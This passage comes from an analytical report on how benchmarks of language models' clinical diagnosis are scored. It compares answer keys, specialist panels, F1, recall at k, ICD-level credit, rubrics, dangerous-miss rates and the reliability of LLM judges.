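Sarvari and Al-fagih also excluded diagnoses that a model could not have inferred, but their judge, another language model, made the decision after reading the tested model's answer. There is good reason to exclude some diagnoses, since it would be unfair to expect a model to find atrial fibrillation from input with no ECGs, medication history or physical examinations. The judge counted each recorded diagnosis as a hit or a miss, or excluded it because the data did not support it or because it wasn't a medical diagnosis. The reported hit rate is hits divided by hits plus misses.

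The table gives four of their results. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows what share of all 14,403 codes each model found.

| Model tested | Judge | Hits | Misses | Set aside | Hit rate | Share of all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 7,229 | 17 | 7,157 | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 5,394 | 181 | 8,828 | 96.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4.1 | 5,767 | 154 | 8,482 | 97.4% | 40.0% |
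| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | 4,630 | 415 | 9,358 | 91.8% | 32.1% |

The hit rate of 97.4% is too generous because it excludes the 59% of reference codes that the judge had set aside. The hit rate across all codes, about 40%, is too harsh because it penalizes the model for missing homelessness and undetectable diseases. The model's real ability must lie between 40% and 97%, which is too wide a range to be much use.

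All the models read the same records, so the number of codes set aside should not depend on which model is being tested. Yet the same judge set aside 876 more codes for o4-mini than for Gemini 2.5. The published examples of the judge's reasoning suggest that it first checked whether the model had named the diagnosis, and considered whether the data supported it only if the model had not. The study's abstract describes the opposite order, but the differing totals fit the examples better. The judge could therefore set aside a diagnosis the model missed, but not one it guessed correctly without support in the data, so it would set aside more codes for a weaker model. If o4-mini had been scored on as many diagnoses as Gemini 2.5, its 4,630 hits would have given it a hit rate of 78% instead of 92%.

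Changing the judge also changed the answer key. GPT-4 Turbo gave one model credit for a body mass index above 40 because the model had mentioned severe obesity as a possible cause of breathing trouble. GPT-4.1 excluded the same code because the record contained no height or weight. Sarvari and Al-fagih recommend GPT-4.1, which was the more careful of the two. No clinician reviewed either judge's decisions in this study, although three doctors had found the method reliable in an earlier one.

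The deeper problem is that the judge can have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is judging. Suppose that a combination of blood results points to a rare disease, and that neither the tested model nor the judge recognises it. The tested model misses the diagnosis, the judge classes it as impossible to make, and the score fails to reflect the model's ignorance. The danger is greatest when a model judges its own answers, as GPT-4.1 did in one of these runs.

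EarlyDx has a milder version of this problem. Its auditor classified the labels once, without using any tested model's answers, so every model gets the same questions. But if language models generally overlook some type of evidence, the auditor will tend to remove the diagnoses that depend on it. Doctors could test for this by reviewing a sample of the rejected labels without seeing the auditor's decisions.

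### Adding the missing evidence

In the 73 DiReCT notes with too little evidence for the discharge diagnosis, Wang and colleagues kept the diagnosis and had physicians add one finding to fit it. In a typical case, the diagnosis was bacterial pneumonia but the sputum culture result was blank. The physicians added a line reporting organisms consistent with *Haemophilus influenzae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the original results went missing from MIMIC.

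The additions raised GPT-4 turbo's accuracy from 33% to 55% when it had only an outline of the diagnostic steps, and from 26% to 59% when it also had the medical criteria for each step. These results are from 2024 and the model is long out of date, but the cases still show how an answer key can reward the wrong behaviour.

On the original notes, GPT-4 turbo did worse when it had the criteria. It stopped before reaching a final diagnosis in 13 cases, compared with 7 when it had only the outline. Under the guidelines, stopping was often right because the note lacked the evidence for a final diagnosis, but the benchmark counted it as an error. The benchmark also counted some answers as correct despite very poor reasoning, such as treating a cough as proof of bacterial pneumonia.

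The added findings make the cases consistent, but they can't make the recorded diagnoses more reliable, because the physicians chose each finding to support the diagnosis already recorded. If the ward doctors had been wrong about the bacterium, the amended note would contain convincing evidence for their mistake. Leaving the notes alone and accepting "pneumonia, cause not established" would have avoided this, though the list of answers would have been less tidy.

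### Asking new doctors

A panel of specialists can reconsider the diagnosis itself. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, did this for 300 patients of a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Two senior specialists separately read each record, including the scans and laboratory results, then agreed on a diagnosis before seeing the one the ward had recorded. A nearly random sample supplied 139 of the cases. The team picked the other 161 because language models disagreed strongly with the ward, so these cannot be used to estimate how often ward diagnoses are wrong in general.

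The panels recorded whether they agreed with the ward's diagnoses in each case, but Bassett and colleagues report scores rather than a rate of disagreement. A jury of three language models scored the ward's diagnoses against the panel's on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.88 in the nearly random sample and 2.58 in the disputed cases. In the nearly random sample, 28 of the 139 ward diagnoses (20%) scored below 2, which the team treat as a severe risk to the patient. But the jury's scores were about a point lower than those of human specialists. After the team adjusted the jury's scores to match the specialists' and set the limit at 2.5, one of the 139 diagnoses fell below it.

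Ward doctors and panels evidently disagreed often enough to matter, but the rate of serious disagreement depends heavily on the scorer. The figures also may not apply to Boston. The Johannesburg wards were busy and short of resources, and the study left out patients whose cases were too simple, which probably raised disagreement.

The panels were sometimes wrong. Bassett and colleagues sent the 20 cases in which the panels and the models disagreed most to their most senior specialists, who could see both sets of diagnoses. Measured against the senior specialists' conclusions, the original panels averaged 2.57 on a combined score for diagnosis and safety, and the ten models averaged 2.93. This is weak evidence that models diagnose better than panels, because selecting the largest disagreements also selects the cases in which a panel was most likely to have made a mistake. It is much stronger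 evidence that two specialists can agree on a wrong answer. Panels also can't examine the patient, as the ward doctors could.

Panels cost about $40 per case in this study. At that price, new diagnoses would cost around $6.2 million for all the encounters in EarlyDx, but only about $280,000 for the 6,975 test encounters. American specialists would charge more. Having panels diagnose even a few hundred cases would let a builder estimate how often the billing codes are wrong.

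A panel can also list the other diseases that were reasonable to consider at admission, which hospital records usually lack. The Johannesburg specialists wrote such lists. The ward notes seldom included them, and scored only 1.99 out of 5 on this point. With such a list, a benchmark could give a model credit for suspecting a heart attack that later tests ruled out.

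## How is an answer with several diagnoses scored?

A benchmark needs a rule for scoring answers that are partly right. The invented patient's reference diagnoses are pneumonia, atrial fibrillation and acute kidney injury. Suppose a model reads her record and answers "pneumonia, acute kidney injury, heart failure, sepsis". It has found two of the three, missed the atrial fibrillation and added two diagnoses that are not in the reference. Under five common rules, the score for this answer ranges from 0 to 0.67.

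In the formulas, m is the number of matches (2), a is the number of diagnoses in the answer (4) and r is the number in the reference (3).

| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | m / a | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Recall | m / r | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2m / (a + r) | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Jaccard index | m / (a + r − m) | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Exact match | 1 if the two lists agree completely, otherwise 0 | 0 |

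The Jaccard index is the number of diagnoses that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. It equals F1/(2 − F1), so it ranks any two answers in the same order as F1 but gives partly correct answers lower scores.

A diagnosis can count only once. The language model that Li and colleagues use as a judge pairs each predicted diagnosis with at most one reference diagnosis. If the answer had included both "pneumonia" and "lung infection", one of them would have counted as an extra.

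Exact match is the harshest rule, because this answer gets the same 0 as one with nothing right. It can also change which model looks better. In CAMP, where models choose from a list of candidate diagnoses, Lu and colleagues report both F1 and exact match. Llama-3.1-70B, working alone, had an F1 of 78.7% and matched the whole reference in 44.3% of cases. GPT-OSS-20B had a lower F1, 75.8%, but matched the whole reference in 60.5% of cases. Presumably GPT-OSS-20B made mistakes in fewer cases than Llama-3.1-70B, but larger ones.

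### Averaging over patients

A benchmark can combine the scores for thousands of patients in more than one way. The table shows two patients for whom the model's answers differ in length and quality.

| | Reference diagnoses | Diagnoses in the answer | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Patient B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Both pooled | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.44 |

Micro-averaging adds up the counts and calculates one F1 from the totals, which gives 4/9, or 0.44. Averaging per patient calculates F1 for each patient and then takes the mean, which gives 0.64 for the same answers. Micro-averaging gives patient B more weight because she has more diagnoses, while the per-patient average weights both patients equally.

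The difference matters because patients with many diagnoses tend to be harder to diagnose. In EarlyDx, the oldest patients had 1.72 reference diagnoses on average and the youngest had 1.42, and all four models that Li and colleagues compared by age did worse on the oldest. Their main results are micro-averages, as are those of CliBench, so patients with more diagnoses count for more. Lu and colleagues instead average F1 over the candidate diagnoses, so a rare diagnosis can count as much as a common one. These different averaging methods make F1 scores hard to compare across benchmarks, even apart from differences in the cases.

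### When an extra guess pays

The scoring rule also affects how many diagnoses a model should list. F1 is 2m/N, where m is the number of matching diagnoses and N is the number of diagnoses in the answer plus the number in the reference. If the model adds a diagnosis that has a chance q of being right, the expected F1 becomes 2(m + q)/(N + 1). This is higher than 2m/N if q is greater than m/N, which is half the current F1.

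For the answer above, m/N is 2/7, or about 29%. Adding atrial fibrillation would raise F1 from 0.57 to 0.75 if it is correct and lower F1 to 0.50 if it is wrong. Adding it therefore raises expected F1 if its probability of being correct is more than 29%.

The threshold is lower for a worse answer. At an F1 of 0.8, a model should add a diagnosis only if it is more than 40% likely to be correct, while at an F1 of 0.2 the threshold is 10%. If none of the diagnoses so far is correct, adding another can't lower the score. With micro-averaging, the threshold is the same for every patient because it depends on the pooled F1. The model isn't given m or the length of the reference during the test, so it would have to estimate both.

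Scoring on precision or recall alone encourages models to list too few or too many diagnoses. An extra guess raises expected precision only if its chance of being right is higher than the current precision, so the safest strategy is to name only the most likely diagnosis. With recall, a model does best by listing as many diagnoses as it can, because an extra guess can raise the score but never lower it.

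Sarvari and Al-fagih, who measured only recall, also encouraged long answers in their prompts. One prompt asked for "as many potential diagnoses as possible" and then for further, more complex diseases. Another asked for up to three alternatives to each main diagnosis. One of their two judges gave a model credit for delirium, which it had mentioned only as an alternative. They asked the models to give evidence for each diagnosis and capped answers at 4,096 tokens, but that leaves room for a very long list. Hit rates above 97% are much less impressive under these conditions.

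### A fixed number of guesses

Recall at k avoids this problem by counting only the first k diagnoses in each answer. If the model lists its diagnoses for the invented patient in the order given above, its recall at 1 is 1/3, because only pneumonia counts. Its recall at 2 is 2/3, and it stays there at 3 and 4 because heart failure and sepsis don't match. No model could score more than 1/3 at k = 1 for this patient, since she has three diagnoses.

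Li and colleagues used this measure to check whether their main results depended on the length of the answers. The small model they trained gave only about 1.2 diagnoses per patient. At k = 5 it found 54% of the supported diagnoses, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 77% for GPT-5.5, which both gave longer lists. At k = 1 it found 51%, level with GLM-5.2 and ten points ahead of Nemotron-550B, which had matched it at k = 5.

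The paper describes this as a reversal of the order, but that doesn't seem to extend to the two leading models, Claude and GPT-5.5. The frontier models gained only 16 to 20 points between k = 1 and k = 5, so these two must have scored about 60% with their first guess, still ahead of the trained model. About three quarters of their correct answers were therefore first guesses.

Recall at k is fair only if a model puts its best guess first. The EarlyDx prompt requests the diagnoses of the encounter but doesn't specify an order, so a model that listed the oldest or most dangerous illness first would lose marks unfairly. A benchmark that uses this measure should request a list ranked by likelihood.

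### Credit for a related code

The scoring described so far marks each diagnosis as right or wrong, but some wrong answers are much closer to the correct diagnosis than others. Benchmarks that use ICD codes can measure this closeness from the structure of the codes. The table compares three pairs of related diagnoses at the five levels that Ma and colleagues use in CliBench.

| Level | Acute diastolic (I50.31) and acute systolic heart failure (I50.21) | Type 1 (E10.9) and type 2 diabetes (E11.9) | Early kidney disease without (N18.1) and with high blood pressure (I12.9) |
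|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Match | Match | No match |
| Category group | Match | Match | No match |
| Category | Match | No match | No match |
| Sub-category | No match | No match | No match |
| Full code | No match | No match | No match |

The heart failure pair gets the most credit. This seems reasonable, since doctors treat the immediate breathlessness in much the same way, although the heart fills poorly in one condition and pumps weakly in the other. CliBench's levels give partial credit for confusing the two types of diabetes and none for confusing the two kidney diagnoses, which is harder to justify. Confusing the types of diabetes can be dangerous, because a patient with type 1 needs insulin to survive. The two kidney diagnoses can describe the same patient, and a model may have no way of knowing that high blood pressure caused the damage. Sarvari and Al-fagih use these two pairs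 to criticise a different grouping of ICD codes, which puts both types of diabetes in one category and the two kidney diagnoses in separate ones.

The broad levels are also easy to match. The invented patient's three diagnoses belong to the chapters for the lungs, the circulation, and the kidneys and urinary tract. A model that answered "asthma, high blood pressure, bladder infection" would get every new diagnosis wrong and still score a perfect F1 at chapter level. In the answer from the start of this section, "heart failure" would match atrial fibrillation at the top two levels, because the ICD puts both in the same group of heart diseases. F1 would then be 6/7 at those levels and 4/7 at the other three.

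Ma and colleagues report each level separately, which is useful, but they also average the five. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, F1 fell from 73% at chapter level to 28% for the full code, and the average of 46% is far from both. The average can also hide changes in how models rank. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo at the three broader levels and lower at the two finer ones, but their averages were almost identical, at 39.3% and 39.0%. If a benchmark is meant to test diagnosis, the category-level score is probably the most useful single figure, since chapters are too broad and full codes depend on details that the notes may not contain.

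### Credit from a rubric

A rubric gives points according to a written description of what a good answer contains, so it can take medical meaning into account. *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) used a simple rubric for 302 published cases, each with a single correct diagnosis. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, giving 10 points for the right disease or a synonym, 5 for a close relative and 0 for a miss. If the patient has Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the answer "muscular dystrophy" gets 5.

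Almasoud then averaged the points and reported the average as a percentage called diagnostic accuracy. A score of 50% could mean that half the answers were exactly right and the rest were misses, or that every answer was only close. The best arrangement of models scored 50.0% and a single model scored 48.5%. The gap is 45 points over all 302 cases, so changing nine answers from "miss" to "close" would produce it.

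The rubric also leaves some important cases undecided. When the patient has viral meningitis, it gives 5 points for "meningitis" but doesn't say how to score "bacterial meningitis". That answer is in the same family of diseases, which suggests 5 points, but it has a different cause, which suggests 0. The difference matters a great deal to a doctor, because bacterial meningitis can kill within hours and the viral form usually passes by itself.

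In EDBench-CP, Wu and colleagues wrote a more detailed rubric that centers on whether the answer named the cause of the patient's chest pain. Discharge summaries list every problem the team treated during the stay, so the judge first picks the reference diagnosis that explains the pain, then grades the answer against it.

| Score | What the answer does | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Names the cause as the primary diagnosis and covers the relevant secondary ones | Heart attack named first; a bloodstream infection from the same stay is missing but not required |
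| 4 | Names the cause as primary, but covers the rest thinly or adds other possibilities | Unstable angina named first; a narrowed stent is missing |
| 3 | Lists the cause only as secondary, or confuses two variants of the disease | Heart failure named first; the heart attack appears further down |
| 2 | Gives a wrong primary diagnosis that would lead to similar emergency care | "Non-cardiac chest pain" for inflamed rib cartilage |
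| 1 | Gives a wrong primary diagnosis that would change the care, omits a time-critical disease, or gives no diagnosis | Inflamed heart muscle for a heart attack |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. An answer loses a point for extra diagnoses only if they are clearly wrong or would lead to harmful treatment. A long list of old illnesses gets no credit.

If a judge applied the same idea to the invented patient's breathlessness, the answer "pneumonia, acute kidney injury, heart failure, sepsis" would probably get a 4. It names the pneumonia first but could lose a point for heart failure, because the usual treatment removes fluid and this patient is already dehydrated. The benchmark would count the answer as correct, although its F1 is 0.57 and its exact match is 0. That is fair if the test covers only the emergency question of why she can't breathe, but too lenient if it covers the whole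 patient, because the answer omits her atrial fibrillation, which could give her a stroke and would not yet be treated.

Two of the rubric's rules can conflict. An answer gets 3 points if it confuses unstable angina with NSTEMI, a type of heart attack, but 1 point if it doesn't name a time-critical disease, such as NSTEMI, that is in the reference. An answer of "unstable angina" for a patient with NSTEMI fits both rules, so the judge has to choose between the two scores.

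### Should a long list cost marks?

In EarlyDx, the reference has about 1.4 diagnoses per encounter. Language models that weren't trained on the benchmark listed between 1.76 and 6.0 on average. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.43 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.78, while the clinician who read the same inputs averaged 2.58.

A model that lists many more diagnoses than the reference is limited in the F1 it can get, even if it finds every correct one. Claude averaged 5.78 guesses against 1.43 reference diagnoses, so finding all of them would have given it a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. The limit is even lower in the main results, which count only the diagnoses that the early evidence supported. Claude had the highest recall of any model in those results, 0.83, but an F1 of only 0.28. Exact match is almost impossible with such long lists, and every untrained model achieved it in fewer than 4% of encounters.

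Li and colleagues tested how much of this was due to format by showing two models five examples of short answers. Claude's lists shrank to 2.76 diagnoses and its F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.40, which halved its distance from the trained model's 0.51. The examples had taught it the expected answer length but had not changed its medical knowledge. GPT-5.5 also shortened its lists, but its recall fell from 0.77 to 0.59 while its precision rose only from 0.27 to 0.30, and its F1 stayed at 0.40. Cutting the untrained models' original lists to one or two diagnoses still left them behind the trained model, so length explains only part of the difference.

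There are good reasons to penalise long lists. A doctor with a list of 20 diseases still has to work out which one the patient has, and might order 20 sets of tests. Without a penalty, the easiest way to improve a score is to list more diseases.

The argument against a penalty is that listing several possibilities is often right. The clinician's F1 on the supported diagnoses was 0.31, lower than GPT-5.5's, with a precision of 0.20. Li and colleagues argue that this results from how the test is designed. The reference omits suspected diagnoses that were ruled out, and the written record doesn't show how ill the patient looks or how hard they are breathing, which helps a doctor at the bedside rule diseases out.

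Between the first and fifth diagnoses, recall for the frontier models rose by at most 0.20. With about 1.4 reference diagnoses per encounter, the four extra guesses added at most 0.28 correct answers per encounter, or about 7% per guess. At Claude's F1 of 0.28, a guess needs a 14% chance of being correct to raise the score, so by this standard Claude should have listed fewer diagnoses. But an emergency doctor who thought a patient had a 7% chance of a clot in the lungs would look for it.

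Some benchmarks are designed not to penalize harmless extra diagnoses. *Synthetic Hospital*, which Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built from invented patients, ignores any predicted diagnosis that appears in the patient's chart but not in the reference. If the model had added "type 2 diabetes" for the invented patient in this report, ordinary F1 would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.50, but under this rule it would have stayed at 0.57. However, the rule also lets a model copy every disease in the chart without penalty. This may help explain why Llama 4 Scout scored 0.55 when it received the chart directly but 0.89, ahead of GPT-5.3's 0.84, when it searched the records itself. Park and colleagues attribute such gains to gathering evidence from several visits, but copying old problem lists could produce similar gains.

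Li and colleagues tried a similar correction for extras that matched only partially supported diagnoses. It raised the trained model's F1 by 0.013 and the other models' by 0.007 or less, and did not change the models' ranking. Most of the extras were not in the record, so no correction based on the record can separate the careless guesses among them from the sensible suspicions.

Exams for medical students handle this better because the examiners list other reasonable answers in advance. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts such an exam for language models. Its judge compares the answer with the correct diagnoses and with a list of other possible ones. It gives points for each diagnosis and for the findings from the history and examination that support it, then divides the total by the maximum. A model that names a disease without giving the supporting findings loses most of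 the credit.

Extra diagnoses are errors if the task is to identify what the patient has, and F1 is then a sensible measure. But reasonable suspicions should not lose marks if the task is to list what a doctor should consider. A benchmark could include both tasks, with a short list of firm diagnoses and a separate list of suspicions with a fixed maximum length. In either case, the prompt should state how long the answer may be and whether extra diagnoses lose marks, because otherwise the score partly measures how well the model guesses the rules.

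### Weighting the dangerous diseases

F1 also suits medicine poorly because it weights all errors equally. N equals twice the matches plus the misses plus the extras, so a missed diagnosis lowers the score as much as an unnecessary one. Missing a heart attack likewise lowers it as much as missing a case of mild anaemia.

One remedy is to weight each diagnosis. In a published example from *Synthetic Hospital*, a man's three acute illnesses have weights of 2, 2 and 3 according to their severity. If the model misses one illness, ordinary recall is 2/3 whichever it is. Weighted recall is 5/7 if the missed illness has a weight of 2, and 4/7 if it has a weight of 3. Someone has to choose the weights, and a different choice could change which model scores highest.

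Li and colleagues instead scored six dangerous conditions separately: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding inside the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke and bleeding in the gut. The last two columns of the table convert their results into numbers of patients. A false alarm is a dangerous disease that the answer named but the record doesn't list, though some may have been reasonable suspicions.

| | Recall | Precision | Missed per 100 recorded cases | False alarms per 100 recorded cases |
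|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | about 26% | 15 | about 240 |
| Clinician | 78% | 44% | 22 | about 100 |
| Trained model | 54% | 78% | 46 | about 15 |

The trained model has the best F1 on the whole benchmark, but it misses nearly half of the dangerous diseases. Its F1 would be the highest even on these six diseases alone, at 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the clinician and 0.40 for Claude, because F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

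The order changes once a miss counts for more. The clinician finds 24 more cases than the trained model but raises about 85 more false alarms, so the clinician is better if one missed case is worse than three or four false alarms. Most doctors would surely accept that for a stroke or a heart attack. Claude finds another seven cases but raises about 140 more false alarms, so it beats the clinician only if a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be reasonable for a condition that a cheap blood test can exclude, but probably not for one that needs a CT scan of every patient.

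These figures are rough because Li and colleagues tested the clinician, Claude and GPT-5.5 on samples rather than the full test set. They mention 200 encounters in which Claude raised 46 alarms and the records contained 14 dangerous diagnoses. If Claude's recall was calculated from that sample, one patient would change it by seven points, which is Claude's entire lead over the clinician.

EDBench-CP reports a dangerous-miss rate alongside its average score, defined as the share of time-critical cases in which the answer scored 1 or 2 on the rubric. The time-critical diseases are heart attack, pulmonary embolism, a tear in the wall of the aorta, a collapsed lung and fluid compressing the heart. Wu and colleagues chose these because each can kill quickly, needs urgent treatment and can be confirmed by a test the model can order. The 400 test patients include 139 such cases, more than half of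 them heart attacks.

The rate puts the leading models in a different order.

| Model | Average score (1 to 5) | Dangerous-miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.25 | 24.5% |
| Hulu-Med | 3.08 | 25.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B has the best average score but misses eight more dangerous cases than Qwen3.6-35B. Eight patients out of 139 is not a large difference, and the gap shrank from 5.7 to 2.4 percentage points when Wu and colleagues compared the models on 307 of the patients, with ECG images added. Hulu-Med, a model adapted to medicine, is better evidence that the average is a poor guide to safety, because its average score is well behind but it is among the three best models at avoiding dangerous misses.

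The dangerous-miss rate also seems to depend less on who grades the answers. When a physician and two versions of the automatic judge graded the same 400 answers, the share marked correct varied by up to 12.5 points and the dangerous-miss rate by 2.2.

However, the dangerous-miss rate has the same weakness as recall: it counts misses and ignores false alarms. The rubric gives at least 3 points if the cause of the pain appears anywhere in the list, and an answer that scores 3 doesn't count as a dangerous miss. A model could therefore bring its rate close to zero by adding all five time-critical diseases to every answer as secondary diagnoses, and it would lose at most a point on some answers. A benchmark that publishes this rate should also publish how often each model names these diseases in patients who don't have them.

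## Can a language model judge whether two diagnoses match?

Precision, recall and F1 are all calculated from a count of matching diagnoses, so a person or a program has to decide which ones match. This is hard because doctors have several names for most diseases. For example, "NSTEMI" and "acute non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction" are two names for the same type of heart attack. Other names look alike but refer to different diseases. Acute cholecystitis is an inflamed gallbladder, while acute cholangitis is an infection of the bile ducts that may need urgent drainage. Some answers match only partly, such as "pneumonia" when the reference is "bacterial pneumonia".

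The table shows how five methods would typically handle an easy pair of each kind.

| Method | "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" (same disease) | "Acute cholecystitis" and "acute cholangitis" (different diseases) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | No match: wrong | No match: right |
| Word overlap | No shared words: wrong | One of two words shared: partial credit |
| Embedding similarity | Close: right | Close: wrong |
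| Mapping to ICD codes | Same code, if the program finds it | Different codes, if the program finds them |
| LLM judge | Match: right | Usually no match, depending on the model and its instructions |

### The cost of strict wording

DiReCT, from 2024, shows how much exact matching can lower measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct only if it equalled the reference name. GPT-4 turbo's accuracy fell from 0.636 with a list of the 65 allowed names to 0.074 without it, which they attributed to inconsistent wording. The accuracy of Llama 3 70B, an open model, fell from 0.502 to 0.037.

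Another result from the same experiment supports them. The models also had to pick out the findings in each note that led to the diagnosis. GPT-4 turbo read the notes almost as well without the list, finding 44% of the physicians' findings compared with 48% with it. Some of the diagnosis names were also hard to guess. The published diagram for heart attacks and related conditions gives the final diagnoses as "STEMI-ACS", "NSTEMI-ACS" and "UA". If the scorer used those labels, a model that answered "unstable angina" got no credit.

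However, the two prompts differed, and Wang and colleagues call the comparison unfair. With one prompt, the model had to choose from the list, and with the other it only had to name one disease. The list also showed how specific the answer had to be. DiReCT divides heart failure into three types by how well the heart pumps, but a model without the list could reasonably have stopped at "heart failure". The experiment can't separate this effect from the effects of spelling or of having only 65 diseases to consider. A doctor could have separated them by rereading the rejected answers. Three physicians checked the automatic scoring of 100 notes, but only how it matched findings and explanations, not diagnoses.

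### Shared words, similar meanings and codes

Word overlap is more lenient than exact matching, but it measures shared wording rather than shared meaning. Wu and colleagues compared several automatic measures with a physician's scores for 400 lists of diagnoses.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with the physician |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Matching runs of up to four words | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | Share of the reference's words that appear in the answer | 0.40 |
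| Category match | Whether both lists fall into the same broad group of diseases | 0.36 |
| LLM judge | Meaning, according to a rubric | 0.74 |

ROUGE-1 recall rose to 0.53 when it covered only the primary diagnosis, the best result for any word-based measure. One list omitted the patient's pulmonary embolism but repeated the other illnesses. It contained 75% of the reference's words, but the physician gave it the lowest possible score. Abbreviations cause the opposite error because they share no words with the full name.

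Wu and colleagues removed general terms such as "acute" and "chronic" before comparing words. This prevents "acute cholecystitis" and "acute cholangitis" from getting credit for sharing the word "acute", but it also makes "acute pancreatitis" and "chronic pancreatitis" identical.

Embeddings can detect synonyms because they turn phrases into lists of numbers, and phrases used in similar ways get similar numbers. But doctors also use the names of related diseases in similar ways. *ClinBench-HPB* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of liver, pancreas and bile duct diseases, points out that acute cholecystitis and acute cholangitis get a high BERTScore, a common embedding-based measure. A stricter threshold would separate more such pairs but also reject more true synonyms.

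ICD codes separate these two diseases, but CliBench and CliniBench use similarity of meaning to find the code for a model's answer, so the same confusion can recur at that step. Short codes also merge diseases that doctors treat differently, such as atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter.

### What the judge is told to accept

An LLM judge can use medical knowledge to recognise that "PNA" means pneumonia and that cholangitis is not cholecystitis. How it scores answers that are too broad or too detailed depends on its instructions.

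The EarlyDx judge is instructed to count two diagnoses as a match even if one is more specific than the other. A model that answers "wrist fracture" can therefore get the same credit as one that names the bone and the side. This undermines one of the benchmark's aims, because Li and colleagues chose free text partly to keep details that short codes lose.

The judge in *ASCENT* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step diagnosis in common clinical situations, has one class for answers that are too specific and another for answers that are too broad. Researchers can then decide how much credit to give each class, and readers can see how many answers that decision affects.

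A judge model that is given the correct answer may also accept a vague diagnosis as a match. *ROUNDS* (2026), which tests how models revise their diagnoses over several turns, avoids this by not telling the judge which diagnosis is correct. The judge, GPT-5-mini, reads the model's answer and a list of possible diagnoses, and picks the one that the answer describes. A program then checks whether that option is correct. This method requires a list of options for each case, which EarlyDx and EDBench-CP don't have.

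### Checking a judge by counting

Li and colleagues checked the EarlyDx judge against a second language model, which counted the same number of matches in 89.7% of 6,975 cases, and against a manual review, which agreed with the judge's count in 94 of 100. These are good results, but they are weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than they seem.

The judge returns only the number of matches, so two judges can return the same count while matching different diagnoses. Suppose a model answers "kidney failure, heart failure" for the invented patient. Both judges would return 1 if one matched only "kidney failure" to her acute kidney injury, while the other rejected that match and wrongly matched "heart failure" to her atrial fibrillation.

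Agreement is also easier when there are few diagnoses to match. The two judges' match counts differed by at most one in 99.9% of cases, but with about 1.4 reference diagnoses per encounter, most cases left little room for a bigger difference. The correlation between their F1 scores for individual cases, a more demanding test, was a less impressive 0.81.

The check covered 6,975 cases, which is also the number of test encounters, so it apparently included only one model's answers. If that was the trained model, which lists about 1.2 diagnoses per patient, matching them was easier than it would be with Claude's lists of nearly six. The manual review was also so small that, with 94 agreements in 100, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 97%. Li and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers were doctors.

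### Fitting a judge to one physician

For EDBench-CP, Wu and colleagues compared their judge's scores with those of an emergency physician with 12 years' experience, who graded 400 answers without seeing the judge's scores. They then revised the rubric so that the judge's scores would be distributed more like the physician's.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from the physician (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.32 | −0.03 |
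| Exactly the same score | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Two or more points apart | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| Correlation with the physician | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Answers marked correct (physician: 58.5%) | 46.0% | 54.8% |

The revision almost eliminated the average bias, but large errors became more common. The first judge consistently scored answers a little too low, while the revised one scores them too high about as often as too low, so its errors cancel out in the average. It is worst at grading partly correct answers. Of the 55 answers the physician scored 3, the judge gave the same score to only 9, scoring 29 lower and 17 higher.

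This is probably an improvement for comparing average scores, but less clearly so for deciding whether a particular answer was right, since the correlation fell slightly. The earlier judge's correlation of 0.77 still shows that the advantage over word overlap did not come from tuning.

Wu and colleagues changed both the judge model and the rubric, so it's unclear which change helped. They also measured the improvement on the same 400 answers they had used to revise the rubric. A fairer test would have used new answers and a second physician, because a rubric fitted to one doctor's scores also picks up that doctor's habits.

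All 400 answers came from Qwen3.8-27B, which later got the best average score on the benchmark. The bias of −0.03 therefore applies to that model's way of writing diagnoses. It might be different for a model that writes longer lists or uses more abbreviations, which could affect the ranking.

### What several doctors show

Two resident physicians checked the judge in *ROUNDS* on 70 diagnoses, half of which it had accepted, without knowing which model had written each answer or what the judge had decided. They chose the same option as the judge in 80.7% of ratings and agreed with each other on 84.6% of items, so by this measure the judge was almost as good as another doctor.

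But it mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. It rarely missed a valid match, while the residents confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted. If the judge accepted 60 answers out of 100 and doctors confirmed the same share, only about 41 would be right. The effect on the benchmark's overall scores should be smaller, because the judge scores only the answers that a simpler program couldn't. The estimate is also based on only 35 accepted answers. Even so, overall agreement is a poor summary of a judge's performance, because a judge can agree with doctors nearly as often as they agree with each other and still inflate the scores.

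*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the same tendency when LLMs judged whether a model's response was appropriate. All four LLM judges approved more of the 50 responses than the stricter of two independent clinicians did. Agreement between judges, such as the 89.7% in EarlyDx, therefore can't rule out that they are all too lenient.

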